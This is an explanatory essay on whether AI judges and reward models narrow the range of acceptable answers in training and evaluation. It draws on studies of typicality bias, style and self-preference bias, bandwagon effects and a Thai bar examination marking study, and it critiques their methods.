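# Do AI judges narrow the range of acceptable answers in training and evaluation?

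## What AI judges do and what narrowing would mean

An AI judge is a language model that scores a piece of writing or picks the better of two, usually written by another language model. The judge may be a general-purpose chatbot following written instructions or a model trained for the job. AI judges became popular because human raters are slow and expensive, and because no simple program can check most of what people ask chatbots to write, such as advice, summaries or stories. Developers use the scores to rank competing systems. They also train new models to earn high scores, so a judge's preferences can pass into those models' writing. If judges favour typical, mainstream answers over equally good ones, people who rely on those models may see a smaller range of answers than they would accept.

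How much narrowing matters depends on the request. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is 5,050, so a judge should give full marks to that answer and none to any other number. But a request for a metaphor about time has many acceptable answers, including "time is a river" and "time is a landlord who always collects", and a judge that steered every writer toward the river metaphor would be judging badly.

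Requests that allow several good answers are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used another OpenAI model to sort short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4. The model put 26,070 in the group that allows several good answers and 8,817 in the group that allows one. The line between the groups isn't sharp, though, because a question with one correct result can allow several methods. A pupil can show that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by pairing them off or by induction, and a judge that gave marks to only one method would add a restriction that isn't in the question.

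AI judges went from rare to common within about three years. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an AI judge. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers checked an AI judge against human judgments. The count leaves out tasks where a program can verify the output, so it mostly covers tasks like dialogue and summarisation, where more than one answer can be good.

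### How a judge reaches a verdict

The simplest judge gives each answer a single score. It might be asked, for example, to rate a metaphor from 1 to 5. Such scores are easy to average, but they are inconsistent and coarse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same judge rated each answer ten times. At least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most common score for that answer. Many pairs of answers also received the same score.

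Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe pairwise choice as the dominant form of AI judging in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. The judge receives a question and two answers, may write out some reasoning, and names a winner. Singh and colleagues built their test pairs from Olympiad-style mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each, so every comparison had a right verdict. When the judge compares the river and landlord answers, neither choice is the right verdict, but it must still name a winner unless the instructions allow a tie.

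A rubric breaks the decision into a checklist. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common set-up in which each request has its own list of weighted criteria. The judge takes the criteria one at a time, writes a short critique and returns true or false. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for the metaphor gives 3 points for comparing time to something concrete and 2 for conveying that time passes, and takes off 1 for a cliché. The river earns 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 points out of 5, or 0.8. The landlord earns 3 points, or 0.6, if the judge decides that collecting rent does not convey the passing of time. The formula is the same for both answers, but whoever wrote the second criterion was probably thinking of a metaphor like the river.

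### From choices to a reward model

Developers often want a number for every answer without running a fresh comparison each time. For this they train a reward model, which learns from preference data to give any answer a score. The data consist of prompts, each with an answer that a rater chose and an answer that the rater rejected. The rater can be a person or an AI judge. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard method. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. They then link rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

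P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probability, because the difference stays the same.

For each pair, the model scores both answers, and the formula turns the difference into a probability. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. This penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty over all the pairs.

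The formula assumes that one underlying scale of quality produced all the choices, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways people violate that assumption. Their preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. They also differ from one another. If raters pick the river over the landlord 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.41. That gap is the same whether every rater wavers between the two or 60% of raters always want the river and the other 40% always want the landlord. The review cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal such groups, and that raters would have to rank three or more answers at once. A reward model can therefore record a split in taste as a small difference in quality, and its output would not show that it had done so.

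### Where the scores go

Leaderboards are the most visible use of AI judges. A judge compares answers from many systems, and the systems are ranked by their share of wins. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) reports that single-judge setups are now common in public leaderboards and companies' internal evaluations, and warns that they inherit one model's biases. When Nvidia released a small model in late 2025, it reported results on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with a creative-writing section, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge.

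Judges also filter training data. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based judge to guide the collection of examples for fine-tuning software-engineering agents, and the resulting agents did better on test problems. This kind of filtering is hard to detect afterward because the new model is never trained on the examples the judge rejected.

A third use comes after training. In best-of-N selection, the system writes several answers to one request, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues found that this improved answers to medical and scientific questions. But it can also hide an answer that many people prefer. In the metaphor example, 60% of the choices went to the river and 40% to the landlord, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. Because the river has the higher score, it wins every time both are among the samples.

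The scores have the most influence in reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A reward from an AI judge or a reward model is a form of AI feedback. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use a judge. The judge can label pairs of answers that developers then use to train a reward model, or it can supply rewards directly while the new model trains. Anthropic says that its model Claude helps produce rankings of possible responses, which the company can use to train future versions of Claude.

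*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the direct route in unusual detail. Nvidia first trained a large open model to act as a judge, partly on human preference data. At every training step, the small model being trained then generated 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 120 calls to the judge per prompt, so Nvidia arranged the answers in a ring and compared each only with the next. The judge reasoned about both answers in a pair, gave each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and gave the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. An answer's basic reward was its average score over its two comparisons. For a later model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia used the same method but compared every pair. Both reports call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, although no person scores the answers during training.

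### Three claims inside one word

People who say that AI judges "narrow" things may be making any of three claims. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that judges underrate good but unusual answers. Testing this requires holding quality fixed, because a lot of odd text is odd because it is bad. For example, human raters could score a large set of metaphors, and researchers could pick familiar and unfamiliar ones that received the same score. The judge would then score both groups. If it rated the familiar metaphors higher across many prompts, that would be evidence of typicality bias, a preference for familiar text at equal quality. But if the human raters also mark down unfamiliar metaphors, the test can show no gap between the judge and the raters even though both are biased.

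Another claim is that when several answers are equally good, the judge keeps favouring the same one. Occasional arbitrary choices do no harm if they are random, because they cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference does not. Developers also have a reason to want ties broken. The training method that Zhang and colleagues studied learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores. When they replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, ties became rarer in all eight of their settings, and the trained models scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. However, the ratings were not consistently more accurate, and the test scores came from another AI judge. Nvidia's recipe breaks ties by formula. If two answers get the same helpfulness score, it raises one and lowers the other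 by the distance between their ranking score and 3.5. If the ranking score is a whole number from 1 to 6, it can never equal 3.5, so two equally helpful answers always end up at least one point apart.

To show that AI judges lean consistently, researchers need answers that many people have found equally good, and repeated verdicts on them with the order swapped. Jiang and colleagues collected the right kind of human data by having 25 people rate each of 750 answers and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs. Scores from judges and reward models tracked the average human rating less well among answers of similar quality than across the whole set. The researchers conclude that the models fail to recognise when answers are equivalent. They may be right, but correlations tend to drop when items are close in quality, because there is less real difference to track, and a second human panel might show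 some of the same drop. A weak correlation also doesn't show whether the judges lean the same way each time.

The last claim is that models trained on the scores produce fewer kinds of answer, which has to be tested on what models write. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. When mapped by meaning, the 1,250 replies formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". This is strong evidence that models give similar answers, but only weak evidence that judges are responsible, since the study did not trace the cause and shared training data could also produce the similarity. To test whether a judge causes the effect, researchers would train copies of one starting model on different rewards, sample from each copy with the same settings, and count the kinds of answer before and after training. Including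 a copy trained on human preferences would show how much of any loss comes from the AI judge and how much from this type of training in general.

### Narrower than whom?

Each of these claims compares the judge with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. The cheapest baseline is a single human rater. People have fixed tastes too, and examination bodies have long dealt with rater effects, which are patterns in scores that come from the marker rather than the work. A rater who loves rivers may well favor a narrower range of answers than any AI judge. But that rater marks one stack of answers, while Nvidia's judge scored 2,048 at every training step. With only one rater for comparison, a researcher also cannot tell whether the judge is narrow or the human is eccentric.

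Statisticians have built tests that compare an AI judge with a panel of human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one panel member at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining members better than the absent one does. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts this to cases where different people rated different items. It replaces one human rating with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the panel holds up. About 100 items are often enough. Both tests reward a judge for agreeing with what the raters have in common. A judge that always returned the majority view would do very well, better than most of the people on the panel, each of whom dissents now and then. The tests can justify replacing a rater, but they are poorly suited to detecting narrowing, because a judge loses credit for liking an answer that three raters in ten love and seven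 dislike.

The widest baseline is the range of opinion in a population. Using it means deciding whose opinion counts and how to ask the question, and both decisions are often easy to overlook with a small panel. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of populations ranging from all the users in a region to licensed radiologists. The way the question is asked can change the result. Ten people who find both metaphors acceptable but slightly prefer the river will vote 10–0 for the river if they must pick one. If the form lets them mark every reasonable verdict, they can record that either metaphor could win.

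Guerdan and colleagues measured the effect of forced choice in a different task, with five commercial models rating whether online comments were toxic. The judge that ranked best under the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity ratings are usually yes or no. Requests like the metaphor leave raters more room to find several answers reasonable, so a forced choice could hide even more of the answers they would accept.

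## How judges come to prefer typical text

Typical text is text that a reader could largely have predicted. A reader who has often seen the phrase "time is a river" can guess the last word from the first three, but few readers would guess "landlord". To test whether raters reward predictability, researchers can measure it with a base model, a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing but has had no training on preferences. Given a request, the model assigns a probability to any answer. The logarithm of that probability is negative, and it is closer to zero when the answer is more predictable.

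### A model of typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use this number to split a reward into parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the request and y the answer. The reward r reflects what raters prefer, and r_true is how useful the answer actually is. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, and ε is noise. The weight α measures typicality bias, so predictability does not affect the reward when α is zero. When α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

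Suppose the river and the landlord are equally good metaphors, but the base model assigns the river 20 times the probability. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so an α of 0.1 gives the river a score about 0.3 higher than the landlord's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would then choose the river about 57% of the time. The noise term depends only on the request, so it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out.

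Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same request that had the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs. If correctness stands in for true usefulness, r_true is equal within each pair, and any remaining link between predictability and helpfulness counts toward α. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

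The size of the effect is harder to judge. The researchers measured log-likelihood per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an α of 0.57 means that raters would choose an answer 64% of the time if the base model found its average token 2.7 times as likely as the other answer's. If the ratio were only 1.2, they would choose it about 53% of the time. But the equation uses the probability of the whole answer, and for a 200-token answer the logarithm of that probability is 200 times the average per token. So 0.57 can't be used directly in the equation, or in the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive from it for how α concentrates a trained model's output.

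### Why people might favour the familiar

Zhang and colleagues draw their explanation from cognitive psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like things they encounter often. The availability heuristic makes easily recalled content seem more likely. Research on processing fluency suggests that people judge easily read text to be truer and better. According to schema congruity theory, people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

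These reasons are plausible, but the HelpSteer test does not distinguish between them, because the ratings don't record how often a rater had met a phrase or how easily the rater read it. A preference for text that is easy to read also may not be a bias. Someone who asks how to remove limescale from a kettle benefits from instructions that are easy to follow, so a rater may be right to prefer the easier of two correct answers.

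Matching pairs on correctness does not control for clarity. Clear, well-organised writing is probably more predictable than rambling, and raters probably find it more helpful, so the regression would credit some of the value of clarity to typicality. Suppose each unit of clarity adds c to the reward, and clarity rises by b for each unit of log-likelihood. The estimate would then be α + c × b, where α is the true typicality bias. If c were 1 and b were 0.3, an estimate of 0.57 would contain 0.27 of typicality bias and 0.30 of real quality. These values of b and c are invented, but the HelpSteer result cannot rule them out. Matching pairs on clarity, length and tone as well as correctness would give a better estimate.

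The estimate α could also understate the total effect of the bias. If fluent text seems truer, as the psychological account predicts, then raters gave typical answers higher marks for correctness too. Matching answers on those marks removes that part of the bias before the estimation. The finding that people favour predictable text in these pairs is fairly secure, but it is still unclear how much of that preference is a mistake.

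### From human ratings to machine scores

HelpSteer contains human ratings, so it cannot show by itself that AI judges also prefer typical text. If predictable wording helps indicate which answer a person picked, a reward model can lower its training loss by scoring such wording higher. Whether it learns to do so depends on the data and on what other signals are available.

The link is weaker for AI judges. Developers have trained most chatbots partly on human preferences, and a chatbot may apply those preferences when it judges. It may also have preferences that did not come from human raters. This matters for reward models trained on AI judges' choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for *REWARDBENCH 2*, many of them on a set of 270,000 comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had picked the winner. An α estimated from human ratings is weak evidence about those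 labels. A more direct test would be to give the matched HelpSteer pairs to an AI judge and estimate α from its scores.

There is also a reason to expect typicality bias in a machine that has never seen a human rating. Every language model has its own measure of how predictable a text is. The usual form of this measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | request and earlier tokens))

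T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text has a perplexity of 4 for that model, and at one fiftieth it would be 50, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. The log-likelihood per token in the HelpSteer test is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so the raters there favoured text with low perplexity for the base model.

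One explanation for self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own text above its merit, is that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they find predictable. A model writes by choosing tokens that it finds likely, so its own answers usually have low perplexity for it. A judge with this bias would favour its own answers even if it could not recognise them, and would also favour anyone else's writing that it found equally predictable. The bias could therefore narrow the range of acceptable answers, because it would put every unusual writer at a disadvantage rather than only giving one competitor an unfair advantage.

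Researchers could test whether a judge model favors familiar text or its own text by having it score two sets of answers, matched for quality by a panel of people. One set would be human-written answers with low perplexity under the model, and the other would be the model's own answers with high perplexity. If the human-written answers scored higher, familiarity would be the better explanation.

### Reward models and familiar styles

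Malik and colleagues found a related bias when they tested whether reward models favour the writing of the language model they were built from. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 requests, and reward models built on three families (Tulu, Llama and Qwen) ranked the answers to each request. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than the other reward models did, and the same pattern held for Llama and Qwen.

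Every reward model scored the same answers, so differences in overall quality cannot explain why Qwen-based reward models favoured Qwen's answers more than Llama-based ones did. The remaining alternative explanation is that a reward model might be better at detecting strengths it shares with its base model. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight, but it was statistically significant and persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. The data also had an effect, since reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which include answers from a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's answers more strongly.

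This bias could matter more in training than its size suggests, because developers have a good reason to pair a model with a reward model from the same family. When Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model with reward models built on Tulu, using similar requests, its average test score rose from 54.1 to about 60. With Llama-based reward models it reached only 54.5 to 56.4, even though those reward models scored higher on the benchmark. So the pairing that works best is also the one where the reward model is most likely to favour the trained model's existing style.

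Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured sensitivity to style directly. They took 2,400 requests, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, from a collection of writing by 24 language models. They scored the 4,800 answers with five reward models and used ten other language models to measure how predictable each answer was. To isolate one model's style, they took its log-likelihood for the answer, adjusted for length, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high result means that the answer is unusually predictable to that model compared with the others.

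All five reward models were sensitive to style. The average absolute rank correlation between reward and a model's style was about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Some correlations were much larger, such as 0.37 (about 14% of the variation) between one small reward model's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Others were negative, down to −0.23, so reward models also penalise some styles.

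These results can't be explained by each reward model favouring the model it was built on. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of 0.06 with Qwen3-8B's style, but 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B's. All five reward models leaned toward Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style. One of the five dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct existed, so it cannot have learned the style from training on that model's answers. Perhaps answers that are unusually predictable to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also tend to be better. Fein and colleagues did not hold quality fixed, so part of what they call style bias could be a reward for good writing.

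Their measure also differs from typicality because subtracting the median removes the shared predictability that α is meant to capture. All ten models would probably assign a high probability to "time is a river", for example, so its score would be near zero. Fein and colleagues provide good evidence that rewards depend on whose style an answer resembles, but their correlations do not test whether reward models favour mainstream text in general.

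### Why a simple correction falls short

If a reward model favours a certain style, developers might hope to find the preference inside the model and delete it. Fein and colleagues did this for simpler biases. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers and computes the reward from that list. For length, the researchers averaged the lists for wordy answers and for concise ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of every list h that lies along it:

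h_new = h − (p · h)p

One reward model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one in 81% of school mathematics problems when the correct solution was concise, but in only 56% when it was wordy. After a correction for this bias, the figures were 82% and 76%. The correction also reduced biases about expressions of uncertainty and, in some reward models, about the order of options.

Fein and colleagues argue that no such correction can work for style. Length is much the same in every answer, but the features that mark a model's style change with the request. A model might typically use a numbered list for travel advice but very rarely for a poem. Style is also hard to separate from content. Defining terms can be a recognisable habit of a model, but it often improves the answer, so correcting for the habit could also remove credit for the improvement.

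The researchers' direct evidence is weaker than their argument. They trained a simple classifier to separate styles using the reward models' internal numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.66 and 0.85. The equivalent classifier for length scored above 0.99 in four of the five reward models. So one direction captures length almost completely, but only part of style. Removing the best direction for style lowered the classifier's score to between 0.53 and 0.62, closer to guessing. But this type of classifier detects only linear patterns, and a reward model can use more complicated ones. The researchers did not report how removing the style direction affected the rewards, which would have been the more telling test.

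### When someone announces the majority view

Typical answers are often popular, so it helps to know how judges react to popularity itself. Bandwagon bias is a preference for whatever most people are said to prefer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, using 500 pairs of answers that people had already compared. The researchers left both answers unchanged but added a statement that a majority preferred the worse one, such as "90% of people believe that R2 is better", and counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

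All eleven AI judges changed some verdicts. OpenAI's o4-mini reversed 8.8% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19.5% and GPT-3.5 43.6%. Some of these reversals may be noise, because judges can be inconsistent when a prompt is repeated.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for such noise by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after a cue. They tested seven AI judges that write out a verdict, five of them from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted option without writing text. Several typed models sided with the claimed majorities, which ranged from 60% to 90%. Across all the biases in the study, the typed models were more biased than the 2026 judges that write text. They also cost about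 one thirty-seventh as much, so developers have a strong incentive to use them.

Lukassen and colleagues also found that most of the cues they tested mainly changed verdicts that the typed model had been unsure about. This is worrying for open-ended requests. For example, a judge may be close to 50–50 between two good metaphors, and a small push toward the more familiar one could decide the verdict.

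The judge in these experiments, however, reads an explicit statement about other people's opinions. Following that statement is a mistake when it favours a clearly worse answer, but if the question is which of two metaphors readers will enjoy, a report that 90% of people enjoy the river is relevant evidence. The experiments show that many judges give weight to a reported consensus, but not that a judge works out which answer is popular and favours it when nobody has mentioned a majority.

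Zhou and colleagues tested how an out-of-place opening affects reward models, which score one answer at a time, but did not run the majority test on them. When they put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer, seven reward models reversed between 15% and 35% of their correct verdicts. Statements about race reversed between 18% and 55%. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as bias about gender and race, and it may well be. But it is also strange for an answer to begin with its author's identity, and a reward model that penalised any strange opening would produce similar results. Testing a neutral opening, such as "I am a software engineer", would help to separate the two explanations.

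### Evidence that points the other way

Some judges reward answers for being different. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 comparisons between answers to scientific questions from SciArena, a platform where 102 researchers had voted. Four openly available AI judges compared the same pairs. For each answer, a program estimated how much of the content had no counterpart in the other answer. A regression then related this and other features to the chance of winning. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning rose when its lead on a feature grew by one standard deviation.

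| Feature | Human researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
| Greater length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

All four AI judges favoured unique content more strongly than the human researchers did, and Qwen did so about twice as strongly as Skywork. This result would be surprising if judges simply preferred whatever is most common. The judges also differed in their preferences on length and number of citations, which makes it harder to generalise about the taste of AI judges.

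The pattern was much weaker in ResearchQA, a second dataset of 169 comparisons. Only Qwen showed a reliable preference for unique content there, at 7.2 percentage points, and the human experts showed none. The sample is small and all its answers came from the same two models, so it can't show which result is more general. Both sets of results are correlations. Noise could also explain part of the gap between people and judges, because erratic voting makes every preference look weaker.

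One part of RewardBench 2 tests how reward models score equally correct answers, using 102 requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model earns credit when the gap between its scores for correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between its highest and lowest scores for correct ones. Leading reward models and AI judges scored between 67 and 91 out of 100, so arbitrary preferences are common but far from universal. Even a perfect score would not rule out typicality bias, because a reward model could score "red" slightly above "indigo" every time and still pass, as long as it scored "brown" far below both.

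The SciArena result is also compatible with typicality bias, because Hou and colleagues measured each answer's uniqueness against one rival answer, not against writing in general. An answer that adds a relevant finding in conventional prose has more unique content than its rival, but its wording may still be highly probable under a base model. The same judge could therefore reward extra content and penalise unusual wording. Adding each answer's log-likelihood under a base model to the regression would show whether these four judges do both.

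## When judges settle on one reading and people hold several

An AI judge could narrow what counts as acceptable even if it did not favor familiar wording. Scoring rules rarely cover every answer people write, and when they don't settle the score, competent raters can read the same rules and reach different scores. If every AI judge adopts the same reading, the scores will not reflect the other readings.

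### Fifteen answers from a Thai bar examination

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, looked for this pattern in law essays. They ran a mock Thai bar examination, for which three trained examiners wrote three questions and a model answer to each. Forty-two students and legal practitioners sat the paper, along with eight language models, and the examiners did not know that any of the answers came from AI. The researchers then chose five participants, and all three examiners and 26 AI judges marked their 15 answers. Every rater worked from the same four documents: the question, the official marking regulation, the model answer and the candidate's answer.

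Under the regulation, a mark out of 10 depends on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. An answer with the correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 if its reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. One question turned on whether a company had to honour a deal with someone who had acted in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case in the model answer. The regulation has no rule for this omission. The table shows how the examiners and three leading AI judges marked the three answers, and their average marks on the other twelve.

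| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disputed | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second disputed | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third disputed | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average of other twelve | 5.5 | 6.25 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.21 | 6.25 |

On the first disputed answer, examiner A thought the missing citation made the reasoning unusable. B and C gave credit because the candidate had argued from good faith, even though the answer didn't name the section. The three AI judges also identified the omission, and their written explanations named section 1023/1. But they called the reasoning acceptable, which doesn't quite match B and C's reading but is closer to it than to A's.

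The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two marks for the same answer, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two marks in the whole set. α is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. For the examiners, D_o was 5.97 and D_e was 9.31, so α was 0.36. For the three leading AI judges, D_o was 1.17 and D_e was 4.98, so α was 0.77.

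Most of this difference in consistency comes from the three disputed answers, which account for 72% of the examiners' observed disagreement (D_o). Without them, α was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the AI judges. So where the regulation decided the mark, the examiners agreed with one another about as well as the judges did.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues counted 22 of the 26 AI judges as agreeing with B and C, because those judges' marks on the disputed answers averaged at least 5. That threshold is generous, since B and C gave marks from 6 to 8, and only 16 judges averaged within that range. But 25 of the 26 were closer to B and C's average than to A's. The exception, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5, and its written explanation matched A's reading, that the missing citation ruled out a higher mark. But it gave the third answer 5.5, so no AI judge reproduced A's reading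 on all three.

Similar marks can also come from different readings. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers between 7.5 and 8, similar to the marks from B and C. B and C had given credit for the reasoning, but GPT-5.4 Mini described it as wrong or incomplete and seems to have given high marks because the conclusions were right.

None of the AI judges here applied the stricter reading, so they accepted answers that A would have failed. They narrowed the range of standards, but that doesn't always narrow the range of accepted answers. Training on their marks would do little to teach a model to cite the decisive section, and a user who shared A's standard would find its answers poor.

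### How much rests on one examiner

All the evidence for a second human reading comes from examiner A. A's average was more than five marks below B's and C's on the three disputed answers, but less than one mark below on the other twelve. So A was treating this omission differently, not just marking harshly throughout. It is much less clear how many other Thai examiners would do the same.

What the result means depends on how many examiners read the regulation as A does. If a third of them do, and the 26 AI judges were independent draws from the same mix of opinion, the chance that no judge would share A's reading is about 1 in 38,000. If only one examiner in twenty agrees with A, the chance is 26%, and the result would be unremarkable. However, the judges aren't independent draws, since four developers made 18 of the 26.

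The sample is also very small, with only 15 answers, and the three disputed ones contain the same omission on the same question. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the 95% range for α was −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and 0.54 to 0.91 for the leading judges. The researchers also didn't let the examiners compare their marking beforehand, to preserve differences in interpretation. A might have given way after a discussion, or persuaded the other two. The study is good evidence that AI judges can converge on a point where experts differ, but it can't show how often this happens.

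The judges may converge partly because they are given the same documents. When the researchers withheld the marking regulation from the three leading judges, the judges' α fell from 0.77 to 0.57. When they withheld the model answer instead, it fell to 0.47. Detailed instructions and a worked solution probably lead different models to base their marks on more of the same reasons.

### Why choosing for agreement favours the majority

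A developer choosing an AI judge will often try several and keep the one that agrees best with a human panel. Averaged across the three examiners, the marks for the disputed answers were 5.33, 5 and 4.83. A judge that gave A's marks would differ from those averages by a mean of 3.7 points, and one that gave B's marks would differ by 1.6. The developer would keep the second judge, even if both gave the same marks to every other answer.

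A judge that gave all three answers a 5 would do even better, missing by less than 0.2, although no examiner gave any of them a 5. Matching the average can therefore favour a compromise that nobody on the panel holds, while matching the most common verdict favours the majority's reading.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that choosing judges by agreement builds in the majority reading, and they are right about a panel like this one. But they did not choose their 26 judges that way, so selection by agreement cannot explain why nearly all of them leaned toward B and C. The judges could have leaned that way because of how developers trained the models, or because B and C's reading is the more natural one.

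Formal tests for replacing human raters have the same weakness. *AltRA-Test*, which replaces a human rating with the AI judge's, simulated raters from a larger and a smaller group with different views. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed, but judges that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

In the Thai marks, replacing examiner A with Claude 4.6 Opus raises the panel's α from 0.36 to 0.72, while replacing B or C raises it only to 0.39 or 0.44. Fifteen answers are too few for a proper test, but this example shows how removing a dissenting examiner can look like an improvement in quality.

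*AltRA-Test* offers two variants for researchers who want to preserve different views. The first fails judges that raise agreement too much as well as judges that lower it. The second runs the test separately within each group of raters, and the paper applies it to ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four AI judges passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one, Gemma-3-12B, passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

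With 13 tests, a judge may fail one by chance. A judge with a 95% chance of passing each test would pass all 13 only about half the time if the tests were independent. Three judges failing in the same group is more suggestive, although a few noisy ratings from that group could have caused all three failures.

### Answers that divide 25 raters

Three examiners are too few to measure how opinion divides. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of 750 answers. They compared each answer's average rating with its scores from six reward models and four AI judges, and with how predictable the answer was to 56 language models.

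The researchers then repeated the comparison on two kinds of subset. For one, they removed answers with unusually high or low ratings, which left answers of similar quality. For the other, they kept only the 2% to 16% of answers (15 to 120 of the 750) whose ratings were spread most evenly over the scale. The machine scores tracked the average human rating less well in both kinds of subset, with a similar drop for the pairs of answers that people had compared.

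Any rater's correlation would tend to fall on answers of similar quality, and a simple model shows how large the drop can be. Suppose a rater's score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. The correlation between score and quality is then:

r = s_Q / √(s_Q² + s_E²)

Here s_Q is the standard deviation of quality among the answers, and s_E is the standard deviation of the rater's errors. If s_Q is 1 and s_E is 0.75, the correlation is 0.80. If the researcher keeps only similar answers, so that s_Q falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.55 even though the rater is as accurate as before.

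Answers that divide people cause a similar problem. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3, so the answers with the most evenly spread ratings also have similar averages. These averages are less certain, too: with 25 ratings, the standard error is about 0.28 when the ratings are evenly spread, compared with 0.1 when their standard deviation is 0.5. The machine scores therefore have to track smaller differences between less certain averages.

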